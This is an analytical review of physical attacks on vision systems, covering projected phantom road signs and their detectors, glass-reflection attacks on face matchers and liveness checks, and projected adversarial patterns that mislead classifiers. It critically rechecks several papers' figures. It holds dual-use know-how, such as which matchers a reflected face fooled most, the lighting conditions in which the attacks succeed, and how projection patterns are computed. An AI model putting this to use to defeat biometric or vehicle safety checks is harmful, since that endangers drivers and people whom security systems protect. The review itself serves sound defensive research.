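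The results for complete systems contain a similar discrepancy. Seven sign detectors accepted between 81.2 and 99.7 per cent of the phantoms on their own. With GhostBusters added, the paper gives the attack's success rate as 0.01 per cent in one place and as below 1 per cent on average in another. The second figure fits the other data better. GhostBusters misses 0.6 per cent of phantoms at the strict threshold, so a detector that accepted 90 per cent of them on its own would still accept roughly 0.5 per cent. A success rate of 0.01 per cent is one phantom in 10,000, and the whole test set had only 5,108 images. The lower figure could be an average over several detectors with no errors at a looser threshold. It could also be the fraction 0.01, which equals 1 per cent, with a percentage sign added by mistake.

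Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. GhostBusters has about one million parameters and took an average of 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card. The researchers timed it on batches of 500 signs, so a sign processed alone may take longer.

### Attacks on GhostBusters itself

An attacker who knows about GhostBusters could compute a projection meant to deceive both it and the sign detector. The researchers tried eight white-box methods of this kind. The committee was more accurate under attack than any of its networks alone, by more than 50 per cent on average.

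They also give a physical reason to expect some resistance to attack. An attacker controls only the light that the projector adds, and cannot change how the wall shifts in the image as the car approaches. Projecting onto a smooth wall avoids the texture of bricks or leaves, but signs are rarely found in the middle of a wall. If the car's headlights fall on the projection, they wash out its details. This reasoning is plausible, but white-box methods normally alter the pixels of a digital image, so the eight tests are only indirect evidence of how the model would handle a computed pattern projected onto a real wall.

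### Later detectors and pictures of people

The patent application's claims cover pedestrians as well as signs, but the experiments used only signs. People should be easier for the depth network in one respect, because a body has depth, while a real sign is as flat as a projected one. Clothes make the surface network's task harder. Road signs come in a few standard designs, so a pattern of leaves on one is suspicious, but a person's jacket may have that pattern.

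*EyeDAS* (Levy, Nassi and colleagues, 2022) tested a related method on people, animals and vehicles. The model compares two or more crops of the same object, taken 200 milliseconds apart and each including a little background. It measures the change in four properties: the pattern of blur, the overall sharpness, the edges, and the share of the image taken up by the larger of two colour groups. As the car moves, a real object shifts against its background, so its crop changes more than that of a picture on a billboard. A small classifier combines the four measurements.

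The researchers took 2,000 objects from dashboard videos of seven cities, about 5 per cent of them pictures on billboards. Seven object detectors accepted between 71 and 100 per cent of the pictures as real. Adding EyeDAS, at a threshold that accepted every real object in the test, reduced this to 2.4 per cent. The detectors' error rates are all multiples of 1/42, so the test apparently included only 42 pictures, and 2.4 per cent is a single picture. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 13 per cent. At its default threshold, EyeDAS rejected every picture but also 3.2 per cent of the real objects.

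Levy and colleagues also trained EyeDAS only on animals and vehicles and then tested it on people. At a threshold that accepted every real person, 7.2 per cent of the pictures of people passed as real. At the default threshold only 1.6 per cent did, but EyeDAS rejected 6.6 per cent of the real people. These cues are therefore useful for people, at least from a moving car, but the error rates are far too high for a car to ignore a pedestrian based on this check alone.

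*VOGUES*, by Muller, Man and colleagues, instead checks whether an object has the right parts. It uses pose estimation to locate parts such as a person's head and limbs, then compares them with the detector's or tracker's label. This should expose a computed pattern that a detector labels as a person although it has no limbs. It is much less promising against a projected photograph of a whole person, because the photograph shows all the limbs.

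Two 2024 papers that cite Nassi and colleagues, *PhaDe* and *DeGhost*, also propose ways to detect phantoms. *PHANTOM*, the December 2025 study of stretched images on the road, still found that practical problems limited existing defences. For example, cars could compare their views of the same spot, but other vehicles may block the view or no car may be near enough to help.

The same study found a correlation of about 0.97 between a detector's internal activations for ordinary images and those for the study's illusions. A check that reused those activations would therefore have little information for telling the two apart. This supports the decision to give GhostBusters separate inputs, such as optical flow and the surroundings with the object blanked out.

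### What remains on a wall-mounted camera

A security camera on a wall does not move, so d in the formula above is zero and stationary points do not shift in the image, whatever their distance. Panning and tilting the camera does not help, because turning it about its lens shifts near and far points alike. Optical flow still registers moving objects, but a projected film of a person walking produces much the same flow as a real walker. A real person standing still produces no flow, and a depth network trained on footage from a car might therefore predict that the person is flat.

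EyeDAS has the same weakness. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that it may perform poorly when an object and its background are both still. They consider this harmless in a car, because a stationary car does not endanger its passengers, but still scenes are normal for a security camera. Their most useful measurement was the pattern of blur, which they attribute to the camera's automatic focus, but many security cameras have a fixed focus. When they left blur out and set the threshold to accept every real object, EyeDAS also accepted every picture.

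The first version of GhostBusters used context, surface and reflected light, but not depth. Nassi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for it, meaning that a randomly chosen phantom would score higher than a randomly chosen real object 99 times out of 100. That version recognised 97.6 per cent of phantoms while rejecting 2 per cent of real objects. In later tests with the same three cues, it recognised only 66.7 per cent of phantoms when the threshold was set so that no real objects were rejected. Results from a wall-mounted camera would probably be worse than either figure suggests, because the researchers trained the networks on road signs.

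Surface is the most useful of the three because it needs only one frame. Its value depends on the wall and the distance. Smooth plaster has no pattern to show through a projection. In the earlier example of a person 20 metres away, each row of pixels covers 15 millimetres. A course of bricks is about 75 millimetres high and fills five rows, but a 10-millimetre mortar joint is narrower than one row and may be too faint to notice.

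Context is harder to use in security than on a road. A sign in the middle of a road is almost certainly fake, but a person on a roof at night may be an intruder, so a system that dismissed people in unlikely places would dismiss some of the most important detections. However, a fixed camera always films the same scene, so the installer can record how tall a person should appear at each point on the ground. The system could then use size, one of the three properties that GhostBusters leaves out. This would detect a projected figure of the wrong height, but not a life-size one with its feet at the base of the wall.

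Light also remains a usable cue in principle, because a projected figure stands out strongly on a dark street. But a car's headlights or a real person in a reflective vest can also be very bright, and a dimmer projection would stand out less.

### Images with no surface behind them

The surface network relies on the texture of the surface the projector lights, and a figure that seems to float may have no such texture. With Pepper's ghost, the camera records the figure's reflection in the glass plus the light from behind the glass. A brick wall there can show through the darker parts of the figure, but a black background adds almost nothing. The surface network would then receive a picture of a person with almost no background texture, and its activations could make the combiner more likely to give the wrong answer. A rotating LED display may leave gaps or streaks in the image, but GhostBusters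 was not trained on such images.

A floating figure in front of a fixed camera therefore removes the depth cue and may remove the surface cue, leaving only context and light. With those two cues alone, GhostBusters recognised 22.1 per cent of the researchers' phantom road signs. The percentage would be different for people, but much of the model's accuracy on road signs came from depth and surface.

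The camera can gain better evidence from light if it has a lamp. The inventors suggest shining a light on the object, for example with a flash, but they report no test of the idea. For an ordinary matt surface, the brightness of a pixel is proportional to

reflectance × (ambient light + projected light)

where reflectance is the share of light that the surface reflects. If the system takes one image with the lamp on and one with it off, and subtracts the second from the first, the ambient and projected light cancel. What remains is reflectance × lamp light. The result shows a real person as a person, but a projected figure disappears and leaves the bare wall. With Pepper's ghost, the subtraction should leave the scene behind the glass and perhaps some glare from the lamp.

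The method works only if the scene stays nearly still between the two images, the projection is not bright enough to saturate the sensor, and the lamp is strong enough to make a measurable difference at the distance of the figure. A printed poster would pass as a real object, because it reflects the lamp's light and its picture remains after the subtraction.

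## A face reflected in glass and the tests for a living face

GhostBusters has few cues for telling a figure reflected in glass from a real object. Face recognition systems have the same difficulty, but many separately check that the camera is looking at a living person. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) laid the reflection of one face over another and found that face-matching software sometimes matched the mixture to the reflected person. At a loose threshold, two of the five models more often matched it to a third person. The study, released in October 2026, also reports that the mixture passed most checks for a living face, but that claim is weaker because every face in the test was a picture on a screen.

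### Photographs, screens and masks

In a presentation attack, someone shows a biometric sensor a fake, such as a photograph, or alters their own features to mislead it. Presentation attack detection (PAD), which companies often call liveness detection, is meant to detect these attacks. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)*, distinguish two aims. An impersonator wants the system to take them for a particular person, for example to unlock that person's phone, so they must both pass the PAD check and match a stored face. Someone who only wants to stay unrecognised, for example at a casino door, must pass the check without matching anyone on the casino's list.

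A printed photograph is the cheapest fake. A video replayed on a phone or tablet adds blinking and movement, and a mask adds the shape of a head. Igene, Hossain and colleagues (2024), in *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)*, also included faces projected onto flat surfaces and onto white 3D-printed masks, which they describe as new to such tests. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* describes a different method, in which a projector casts computed patterns of light onto a face. An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed fake video directly into the system. Results from presentation attack detection (PAD) tests are of little use in judging this attack, because no fake is presented to the camera.

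### How a camera can check for a living face

The simplest checks use only the ordinary colour image. *SHIELD* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether general-purpose AI models can recognise fake faces, lists cues such as gloss, reflections and the visible edge of a phone or a sheet of paper. A screen also has a grid of pixels, which can interfere with the camera sensor's own grid. If the screen's pixels are 0.1 millimetres apart and each camera pixel covers 0.11 millimetres of the screen, the two grids move in and out of alignment every 1.1 millimetres (0.1 × 0.11 / 0.01). The image then contains faint stripes, called moiré, that skin does not produce. The stripes disappear if the camera is too far away or too poorly focused to resolve the screen's pixels.

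One team in the LivDet-Face competition used video to estimate a pulse from slight colour changes in the skin. It accepted a face as real if the rate was between 40 and 100 beats a minute.

Two cameras can test whether a face has depth. With the lens and sensor from the earlier example, the cameras 3 centimetres apart and a face half a metre away, a point on the cheek shifts by 80 pixels between the two images, and the tip of the nose, 2.5 centimetres closer, shifts by 84. On a photograph held upright, nose and cheek shift by the same amount. At 5 metres the difference between a real nose and cheek falls to 0.04 pixels, so this test suits a phone or a door terminal far better than a street camera.

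Livne, Aviv and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Depth in State-Of-The-Art Face Authentication?*, tested such a pair of cameras on faces less than a metre away. Their model rejected 99.8 per cent of 510 images of printed faces and 96.2 per cent of 446 images of faces on screens, while accepting 97.2 per cent of 3,580 images of real people. They made the fakes in its training set by digitally flattening pictures of real faces, so the model could not have learned to detect paper texture or screen edges. This supports their view that it relied on geometry.

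Structured light uses the same geometry but replaces one camera with a small projector. The projector casts a known pattern, usually infrared dots, and the camera measures how far each dot lands from its expected position. This also works on smooth skin, where matching points may be hard to find with two ordinary cameras.

Phone and tablet screens emit almost no near-infrared light, so a face on a screen looks dark in an infrared image, whereas skin reflects the light of an infrared lamp. A thermal camera detects the heat that a face gives off. The company Dermalog entered the only hardware system in LivDet-Face. The system combined a thermal sensor with a depth camera and averaged the scores of eight thermal images before deciding.

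A challenge-response check asks the user to do something unpredictable, such as turn their head. A photograph cannot respond, and a replayed video passes only if it shows the right movement at the right moment. Some systems instead flash coloured light from the phone's screen and check how the face reflects it. Engineers call a check active if it needs the user's cooperation and passive if it only analyses what the camera records.

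### How testers count the errors

The standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024) define the usual error rates in their standard 30107-3. A "bona fide" presentation is an honest attempt by a real user. The two basic rates are

APCER = attacks accepted as bona fide / all attacks of that type

BPCER = bona fide presentations rejected as attacks / all bona fide presentations

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. A stricter threshold lowers APCER and raises BPCER, so neither rate means much without the other.

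The standard defines APCER separately for each type of fake and recommends judging a system by the highest rate. Suppose a check misses 10 of 1,000 photographs and 40 of 100 masks. Pooling them gives an error rate of 4.5 per cent, but an attacker who can obtain a mask will succeed 40 per cent of the time. For similar reasons, a report that gives only the average of APCER and BPCER does not conform to the standard, although many research papers still use that average. ISO/IEC also warn that the results give no information about types of attack the testers did not try.

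A further measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), is the share of impersonation attempts that the whole system accepts. It depends heavily on how strictly the system compares faces. In an example in the standard, the system accepts none of the attacks at one threshold but rejects 65 per cent of genuine users. At another, it rejects only 1 per cent of genuine users but accepts 41 per cent of the attacks. The standard therefore requires testers to also report the sum of IAPAR and the share of genuine users rejected.

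### What current checks miss

Some algorithms detect printed and displayed faces very well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on stored images. At a threshold that rejected 1 per cent of real people, four algorithms accepted none of the 1,417 images of printed or displayed faces. Most of these images showed the edges of the sheet or tablet and the hands holding it. In closer views that excluded them, every algorithm made more errors, some many more, though the best still accepted only 0.5 per cent. Fakes of an undisclosed type were much harder to detect, and even the best algorithm accepted 13 per cent of them.

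The US Department of Homeland Security has tested presentation attack detection (PAD) by having people carry out attacks in front of smartphones. In an early round, the median system missed 2 per cent of attacks with screens and printouts, but one missed 88 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes the results from March 2026, in which only one of the 12 passive systems met the department's limit for accepted attacks. That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7 per cent of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of real users and took 2.3 seconds. One of the six active systems accepted no attacks but rejected about 6 per cent of real users. Another, from Idemia, accepted 3.3 per cent of attacks and took 23 seconds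 per user.

Projected faces were among the nine types of fake in LivDet-Face. The best entries had average error rates of 4.93 per cent on images and 4.13 per cent on videos, and Dermalog's thermal and depth camera averaged 3.12 per cent. Each figure averages the rate at which fakes were accepted as real (APCER) and the rate at which real faces were rejected (BPCER), across all types of fake, so an entry with a low figure may still have recognised projections poorly.

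A check can also fail when the faces, cameras and rooms differ from those in its training images. *CPG-PAD* (2026) compares models trained on two collections of faces and tested on two others. Six methods from 2020 to 2023 had average errors between about 20 and 26 per cent, a 2024 method had 5.64 per cent, and the paper's own method had 2.46 per cent. In a similar test, *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports an error of 3.74 per cent. The newest models therefore handle unfamiliar images much better, and results from older designs may not apply to them.

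Surveillance is a harder setting than any of these tests. NIST's images show one cooperative person near the centre of the picture. People walking past a street camera do not turn their heads on request, and most are too far away for a small stereo camera to measure their noses. ISO/IEC note that a border checkpoint under an officer's constant watch may not need PAD, while a cash machine that relies on biometrics alone probably does. Street cameras usually lack PAD, and no officer is there to watch the people passing by.

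### How a pane of glass mixes two faces

Pepper's ghost is a stage illusion made with a tilted sheet of glass. According to the wiki host Fandom, it is named after John Henry Pepper, who popularised it. In the Ghost Attack, a camera in the audience's place captures one face through the glass and the reflection of another face from a tablet.

The Fresnel equations give the share of light that a single glass surface reflects. Light has two directions of vibration, or polarisations, relative to the surface, and each reflects differently:

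Rₛ = ((cos θᵢ − n cos θₜ) / (cos θᵢ + n cos θₜ))²

Rₚ = ((cos θₜ − n cos θᵢ) / (cos θₜ + n cos θᵢ))²

Here θᵢ is the angle at which the light arrives, measured from a line perpendicular to the glass, θₜ is its angle inside the glass, and n is the refractive index, about 1.5 for ordinary glass. Snell's law, sin θᵢ = n sin θₜ, gives an inner angle of 28.1 degrees for light that arrives at 45 degrees. The cosines are then 0.707 and 0.882, so

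Rₛ = ((0.707 − 1.323) / (0.707 + 1.323))² ≈ 0.092

Rₚ = ((0.882 − 1.061) / (0.882 + 1.061))² ≈ 0.008

Unpolarised light contains equal amounts of both polarisations, so the front surface of a pane reflects the average, about 5 per cent. The back surface reflects some of the light as well. With repeated reflections inside the glass included, the pane reflects 2R / (1 + R) of each polarisation, where R is the fraction a single surface reflects. This comes to 16.8 and 1.7 per cent, an average of about 9 per cent.

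Fitzsimmons and Czajka also estimate that the glass reflects 9 per cent of the light. The formula they print covers only one surface and would give 5 per cent, so their estimate probably includes both surfaces. But a tablet's liquid-crystal screen normally emits polarised light, so the glass could reflect anywhere from 1.7 to 16.8 per cent, depending on the tablet's orientation.

The camera receives the sum of the two faces:

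captured light = (1 − R) × light from the face behind the glass + R × light from the tablet

The researchers measured the strength of the attack as the brightness of the tablet divided by the brightness of the face behind the glass, before either reached the pane. This ratio makes the reflection sound stronger than it was. With R at 9 per cent, the mixture at the camera is as follows:

| Tablet's brightness relative to the other face | Reflection's share of the light at the camera |
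|---|---|
| Equal | 9% |
| 2 times | 17% |
| 5 times | 33% |
| 10 times, the strongest setting | 50% |

Even at the strongest setting, then, the camera received about equal amounts of light from the two faces.

To reach that setting, the researchers dimmed the laptop that displayed the face behind the glass. They could not have dimmed a living face this way, because its brightness depends on the light in the room. Under 500 lux of indoor light, skin that reflects 40 per cent of the light has a brightness of about 64 nits (500 × 0.4 / π). A tablet at 1,000 nits, the maximum the researchers give for theirs, would add a reflection of 90 nits, which is brighter than the skin. In sunlight of 40,000 lux, the same skin would have about 5,100 nits, and the reflection would make up less than 2 per cent of the combined light. These figures support the researchers' concern about indoor terminals, but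 the attack would be hopeless in full sun.

### What the face matchers accepted

The researchers used photographs of 100 people from an existing research collection. For each person, they displayed the photograph on a laptop, reflected another person's face over it at strengths from zero to the maximum, and filmed the result with a phone for 12 to 15 seconds. They sampled every fifth frame, which gave 8,482 frames, or about 85 per video. Sampling a whole video this way at 30 frames a second would give 72 to 90 frames, so the sample apparently includes stretches with a weak reflection or none, and the rates below probably understate the effect of a strong reflection.

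A face matcher converts each face image into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and compares the vectors. Many matchers use the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the matcher accepts the two images as the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that exceed the threshold. Fitzsimmons and Czajka set thresholds for false match rates of 5 and 1 per cent and tested five openly available matchers. The table gives the share of frames that each accepted as somebody other than the person on the laptop.

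| Matcher | Accepted at a 5% false match rate | Of all frames, matched the reflected person | Of all frames, matched a third person | Accepted at a 1% false match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 0% | 5.52% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 0% | 7.26% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 20.35% | 2.84% |
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 25.34% | 13.67% |

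ArcFace has the highest total, the headline figure of 32.75 per cent, but it matched the reflected person in only 6.73 per cent of frames. At the stricter threshold it never did so, and nearly all of its errors involved a third person. Someone trying to pass as a chosen target would have had the most success against buffalo_l, which the researchers describe as the newest of the five. All of its errors were matches with the reflected person, and most remained at the stricter threshold.

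MagFace was the most resistant. The researchers attribute this to its training, which ties the length of the vector to image quality. However, it failed to match 14.81 per cent of the photographs to the right person even without a reflection. At the 5 per cent setting, the other four matchers made no such errors.

The attack looks much more successful when counted by video instead of by frame. ArcFace accepted at least one frame from 99 of the 100 videos, and buffalo_l did so for 27. A terminal that opens on a single matching frame would be that vulnerable, but one that requires several matching frames might be less vulnerable.

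The test also departs from the ISO/IEC standard, which says that the person presenting an impersonation attack must not be enrolled, because the system might recognise the face beneath the fake. The people on the laptop were enrolled, and ArcFace still matched them in 57 per cent of frames. If they had not been enrolled, some of those frames might have matched somebody else, so the published rates could be too low for an attacker who is not enrolled.

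### A third person on a watchlist

In one of the paper's examples, VGG-Face matched a mixture of two people's faces to a third person. This error doesn't help an attacker at a door where the system compares each visitor with one claimed identity. A watchlist system, however, compares every face on camera with everybody on the list and alerts a guard if any similarity exceeds the threshold. There, a match with a third person is a false alarm that sends the guard to look for somebody who is neither in front of the camera nor in the reflection.

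An alert for the reflected person would also be false, since that person is absent, but the camera image would show their features. A guard who compared the image with the photograph on the list might well confirm the alert. If the alert were for a third person, the guard would have a better chance of noticing that the faces differ. ISO/IEC note that some identification systems always return their strongest candidate, whatever the score, which makes the guard's judgement even more important.

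A loose threshold explains much of ArcFace's result. At a false match rate of 5 per cent, searching for any face among 98 uninvolved people should produce about five false matches. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹⁸, or 99 per cent. These matches normally do no harm because the right person scores higher. But when a reflection makes the image less like the person photographed, someone else can easily score highest without closely resembling the combined image.

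By the same reasoning, AdaFace and buffalo_l should have matched many third people, yet they matched none in 8,482 frames. The researchers set the thresholds using pairs of faces from three other collections, and these two matchers' actual false match rate on the 100 people was evidently far below 5 per cent, so the comparison between matchers is less fair than it appears in the table.

The reflection may still have an effect of its own. When the researchers blended pairs of faces by computer, ArcFace matched 5 per cent of those images to a third person, compared with 25 per cent of the frames with reflections. They suggest that optical mixing leaves fewer digital traces. Other possible causes are lost contrast and the slight double image produced by the two surfaces of the glass. A reflection of a plain grey card would have helped to separate these explanations.

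Operators of real watchlists need much stricter thresholds, as a simple calculation shows. With a false match rate f and N people on the list, the chance that an innocent passer-by triggers an alert is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, again assuming independent comparisons:

| False match rate | 100 people on the list | 1,000 people on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
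| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

At either threshold in the Ghost Attack study, a watchlist would produce constant false alarms without any attacker. The Department of Homeland Security measured matchers at a false match rate of 0.01 per cent, which is 500 times lower than 5 per cent. That rate applies to randomly chosen pairs of people, and Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system falsely matched people of similar demographics about 11 times as often. For somebody demographically similar to all 100 people on a watchlist, the chance of a false alert would rise from 1 to about 10 per cent.

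Stricter thresholds are feasible. At a false match rate of 0.0001 per cent, Livne and colleagues' version of ArcFace missed 15 per cent of genuine matches with single images and 3 per cent with a pair of cameras. Fitzsimmons and Czajka published no results for thresholds this strict, and suggest that they might require a stronger reflection. In their study, lowering the false match rate from 5 to 1 per cent reduced ArcFace's matches with third people from 25.34 to 13.46 per cent of frames. The figure at 0.01 per cent is unknown, so the study does not establish that a reflection would set off false alarms on a well-configured watchlist.

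### Laptop pictures in place of living faces

The researchers also ran three PAD models on the frames. They calibrated the models to reject 1 per cent of bona fide faces and report the share of frames that each accepted as living:

| PAD model | No reflection | Full-strength reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.25% | 94.50% |
| DeepPixBiS | 89.75% | 79.50% |
| DeepFace | 95.00% | 89.25% |

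Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that the attack substantially evades all three PAD models. But the "living" faces in the column without a reflection were photographs on a laptop screen. These are themselves presentation attacks, and a sound PAD model should have rejected nearly all of them. The models accepted 90 to 95 per cent, even though the researchers had trained two of them on collections that include printed or replayed faces.

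The table therefore mainly shows that these models could not recognise a laptop screen under these conditions. The reflection did not help the fake to pass. DeepPixBiS and DeepFace rejected the fake more often when the reflection appeared, and MobileNetV2 hardly changed. The percentages are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests a sample of 400 frames, and the difference for MobileNetV2 would then be a single frame. The researchers attribute MobileNetV2's apparent rise in acceptance to the way it averages features over the whole image, but these data give little reason to think that acceptance rose.

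The researchers say they recorded photographs on a laptop because this makes the experiment easier to reproduce and avoids the procedures required for research on human subjects. They also filmed the laptop without a reflection to measure any effect of the screen. The matchers recognised most of those recordings, and the PAD models rejected fewer than 6.67 per cent of them, according to the paper. The researchers conclude that using living people would not change their main findings.

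This defence is reasonable for the matchers, because a matcher only needs the features of a face, and four of the five recognised every unaltered recording at the looser threshold. For PAD the argument is circular, because a low rejection rate could equally mean that the recordings resemble living faces or that the models fail to detect screens. The 6.67 per cent figure also conflicts with the researchers' own results, in which DeepPixBiS rejected 10.25 per cent of the faces without a reflection. A convincing test would film living people through the glass and use a PAD model that demonstrably rejects ordinary screens, such as one of the algorithms that did well in NIST's evaluation.

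The study has better evidence about a related safeguard, morphing attack detection, which looks for images that blend two people. At a threshold that rejected 3 per cent of genuine images, two of the four detectors caught every computer-made blend, but one missed 20 per cent of the frames with reflections and the other missed 50 per cent. Some of those frames may have contained little or no reflection, so the true miss rates could be lower. Still, a detector trained on digital blends may well miss an optical one.

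According to the paper, the attack defeats matching, presentation attack detection and morph detection "simultaneously", but the paper reports a separate rate for each check, not the share of frames that passed all three. If the outcomes were independent, about 1 per cent of frames (0.093 × 0.80 × 0.16) would have passed buffalo_l, DeepPixBiS and the strictest morph detector as the reflected person.

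### How other sensors would respond to the reflection

The researchers tested no camera that measures depth directly, though they note that some of their models, such as DeepPixBiS, estimate depth from an ordinary image. A depth camera might not stop the attack they describe, in which a living person stands behind the glass. Infrared dots would pass through the pane and land on that person's head, so the camera would measure a real three-dimensional face and could accept it. If nobody stood behind the glass, the dots would land on the background, and the camera would find no face where the reflection appears.

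A near-infrared image should be more useful, because the tablet emits almost no infrared, so the reflection would vanish and leave only the person behind the glass. A system that matched faces in infrared would recognise the attacker instead of the target. A thermal camera should also detect the attack, because ordinary glass blocks most of the heat radiation from a face. The camera would record a pane at about room temperature where a warm face should be.

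It is harder to judge whether a challenge-response test would catch the attack. The living person can blink or turn on request, but the reflected features would have to match those movements. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that an attacker could adjust the reflection in real time, though they did not test this.

Polarisation could provide another check. By the Fresnel equations, a pane at 45 degrees reflects about ten times as much of one polarisation as of the other (16.8 against 1.7 per cent). If a camera took two images through polarising filters at right angles, aligned with the glass, the reflected face would be bright in one and faint in the other. A living face without glass in front of it would look much the same in both. The reflection's brightness would differ less between the images if the filters were turned 45 degrees from this alignment, so a practical system would need to compare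 more than two orientations.

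## Computed patterns, projected or printed, that models misread

Unlike a projected pedestrian or a reflected face, a computed pattern need not look like the object a model detects. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) printed a poster that looks much like bare road. In sunlight, it caused false vehicle detections in 49.4 per cent of trials. Projected patterns have mostly made models misclassify or miss real objects, and none of the projector experiments below made a model detect a person in an empty place.

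HyperFace, a textile design that the artist Adam Harvey presented in 2016, is an early example of a pattern that creates false detections. Harvey designed its light and dark shapes to make a widely used face detector find faces in the cloth. The detector compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, so a designer could work out fairly directly which shapes would trigger it. Modern networks have millions of parameters, so attackers normally use an algorithm to search for a pattern.

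### Why projecting the computed image is not enough

An algorithm that attacks a digital image can set every pixel to any value. A projector can't, because it only adds light, and the surface then reflects some colours better than others. (The projectors here throw ordinary light onto a surface, unlike lasers that form patterns by diffraction or attacks that send light into the lens.) Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, describe the path from projector to camera with one equation for each pixel:

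g = V × M(f) + b

Here f holds the red, green and blue values sent to the projector, and M describes how strongly the projector responds to them. V is a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how the surface and the camera turn the projector's three colours into the three recorded colours. The last term, b, is the contribution of all other light.

The red paint on a stop sign might reflect 60 per cent of red light but only 5 per cent of blue. If full projector light on a perfect white surface just fills the camera's range of 255 levels, turning the blue from zero to full raises the camera's blue value by about 13 levels on the paint, compared with 204 on white lettering that reflects 80 per cent. The projector therefore cannot produce a pattern that needs strong blue on the red paint, whichever algorithm computed it.

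To make some areas darker, the researchers first light the whole object with plain grey and then dim the projector in places. They judge how faint a pattern is by comparing the result with the grey-lit object, not with the object before the projector was on. Someone who sees the projector switch on will notice the grey light, but someone who arrives later may not.

The attack, called OPAD, includes this equation in its search. After each step, the algorithm works out which projector values would produce the desired camera image, limits them to what the projector can show, and recalculates the image. The researchers tested OPAD on two image classifiers, which, unlike object detectors, give one label to the whole picture. They tried to make the classifiers give real objects a particular wrong label and succeeded in 31 of 64 attempts. Results varied widely by object. All 16 attempts worked on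 a cardigan, but 8 worked on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear.

They also compared OPAD with the method of a 2020 feasibility study that projected patterns onto faces, with a pool of 50 subjects. That method applies the same colour correction to the whole scene, although each part of a surface reflects light differently. On a book, OPAD produced 10 of 15 chosen labels. The older method produced 3, all of which OPAD also produced. If the two methods were equally effective, all seven differences would favour OPAD about once in 128 comparisons. This is good evidence that modelling how each part of the surface reflects light helps, at least for this book.

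### From a single pixel to a hidden stop sign

The earliest work avoided modelling the light path by testing every candidate pattern with a real projector. Nichols and Jasper did this in 2018 with a camera and projector that each used only 32 × 32 pixels. According to *SPAA* (Huang and Ling, 2020), this earlier work changed one projector pixel at a time, so the search involved only five numbers: two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. Each attack still took hundreds of real projections.

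This approach is impractical for larger patterns. To measure how each colour value of a 256 × 256 pattern affects the result, an attacker would need 196,608 projections (256 × 256 × 3) for a single step of the search. Huang and Ling instead trained a neural network, PCNet, to predict what the camera would record. One part of PCNet learns how the scene bends the projected image, and the other learns how it changes the colours. An attacker can then run the search on a computer and project only the finished pattern. In one example, the projection changed a classifier's label from soccer ball, with 99 per cent confidence, to table lamp, with 63 per cent confidence.

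In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) applied the method to road signs. They projected patterns onto a real stop sign to make two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, miss it and two sign classifiers mislabel it. Their projector added about 800 lux to the sign. The table gives the share of video frames in which each model failed to recognise the sign under the pattern computed for that model. The contrast is calculated with the earlier formula for projected light.

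| Ambient light | Highest contrast | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 to 1 | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 3.7 to 1 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 to 1 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat higher rates for the two sign classifiers in brighter light, such as 69.05 per cent instead of 57.5, but the trend is the same. At 600 lux, far dimmer than full daylight, most of the attacks had nearly stopped working.

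The researchers also drove a car towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset, when the ambient light was about 120 lux. Both sign classifiers failed in every frame, and both detectors missed the sign in over 77 per cent of frames. The researchers had computed the patterns indoors beforehand, so they did not need to measure the scene again that evening. They did not test whether a car's own software would have ignored the sign.

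### CAPAA and several classifiers

A pattern computed for one model and one camera position may fail when either changes. *CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to handle a change of model by computing one pattern against three classifiers (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception v3). At each step, the algorithm adds up the errors the pattern causes in all three. It also finds the parts of the object that most influence the classifiers and concentrates the changes there, because a pattern on the background may disappear from view when the camera moves.

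Researchers compared CAPAA with SPAA by projecting patterns onto ten objects and photographing each at seven camera settings: the original one, four angles up to 30 degrees to either side, and two changes of focal length. CAPAA produced a wrong label in 82.02 per cent of trials, against 64.68 per cent for SPAA. A version of CAPAA that did not concentrate the changes also scored 82.02 per cent. Concentrating them made the pattern less visible but no more effective on average.

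The comparison with SPAA is less fair than it seems. The paper states that computing a separate SPAA pattern for each classifier gives SPAA an advantage, but two thirds of SPAA's trials evidently used a pattern computed for a different classifier. Ten objects, seven camera settings and three classifiers make 210 trials, yet one of SPAA's rates, 68.73 per cent, does not match any whole number out of 210. It matches 433 out of 630, the number of trials if the researchers tested each of the three SPAA patterns on all three classifiers. If SPAA had always fooled the classifier its pattern was computed for, a success rate of about 47 per cent on the other two would give the published average.

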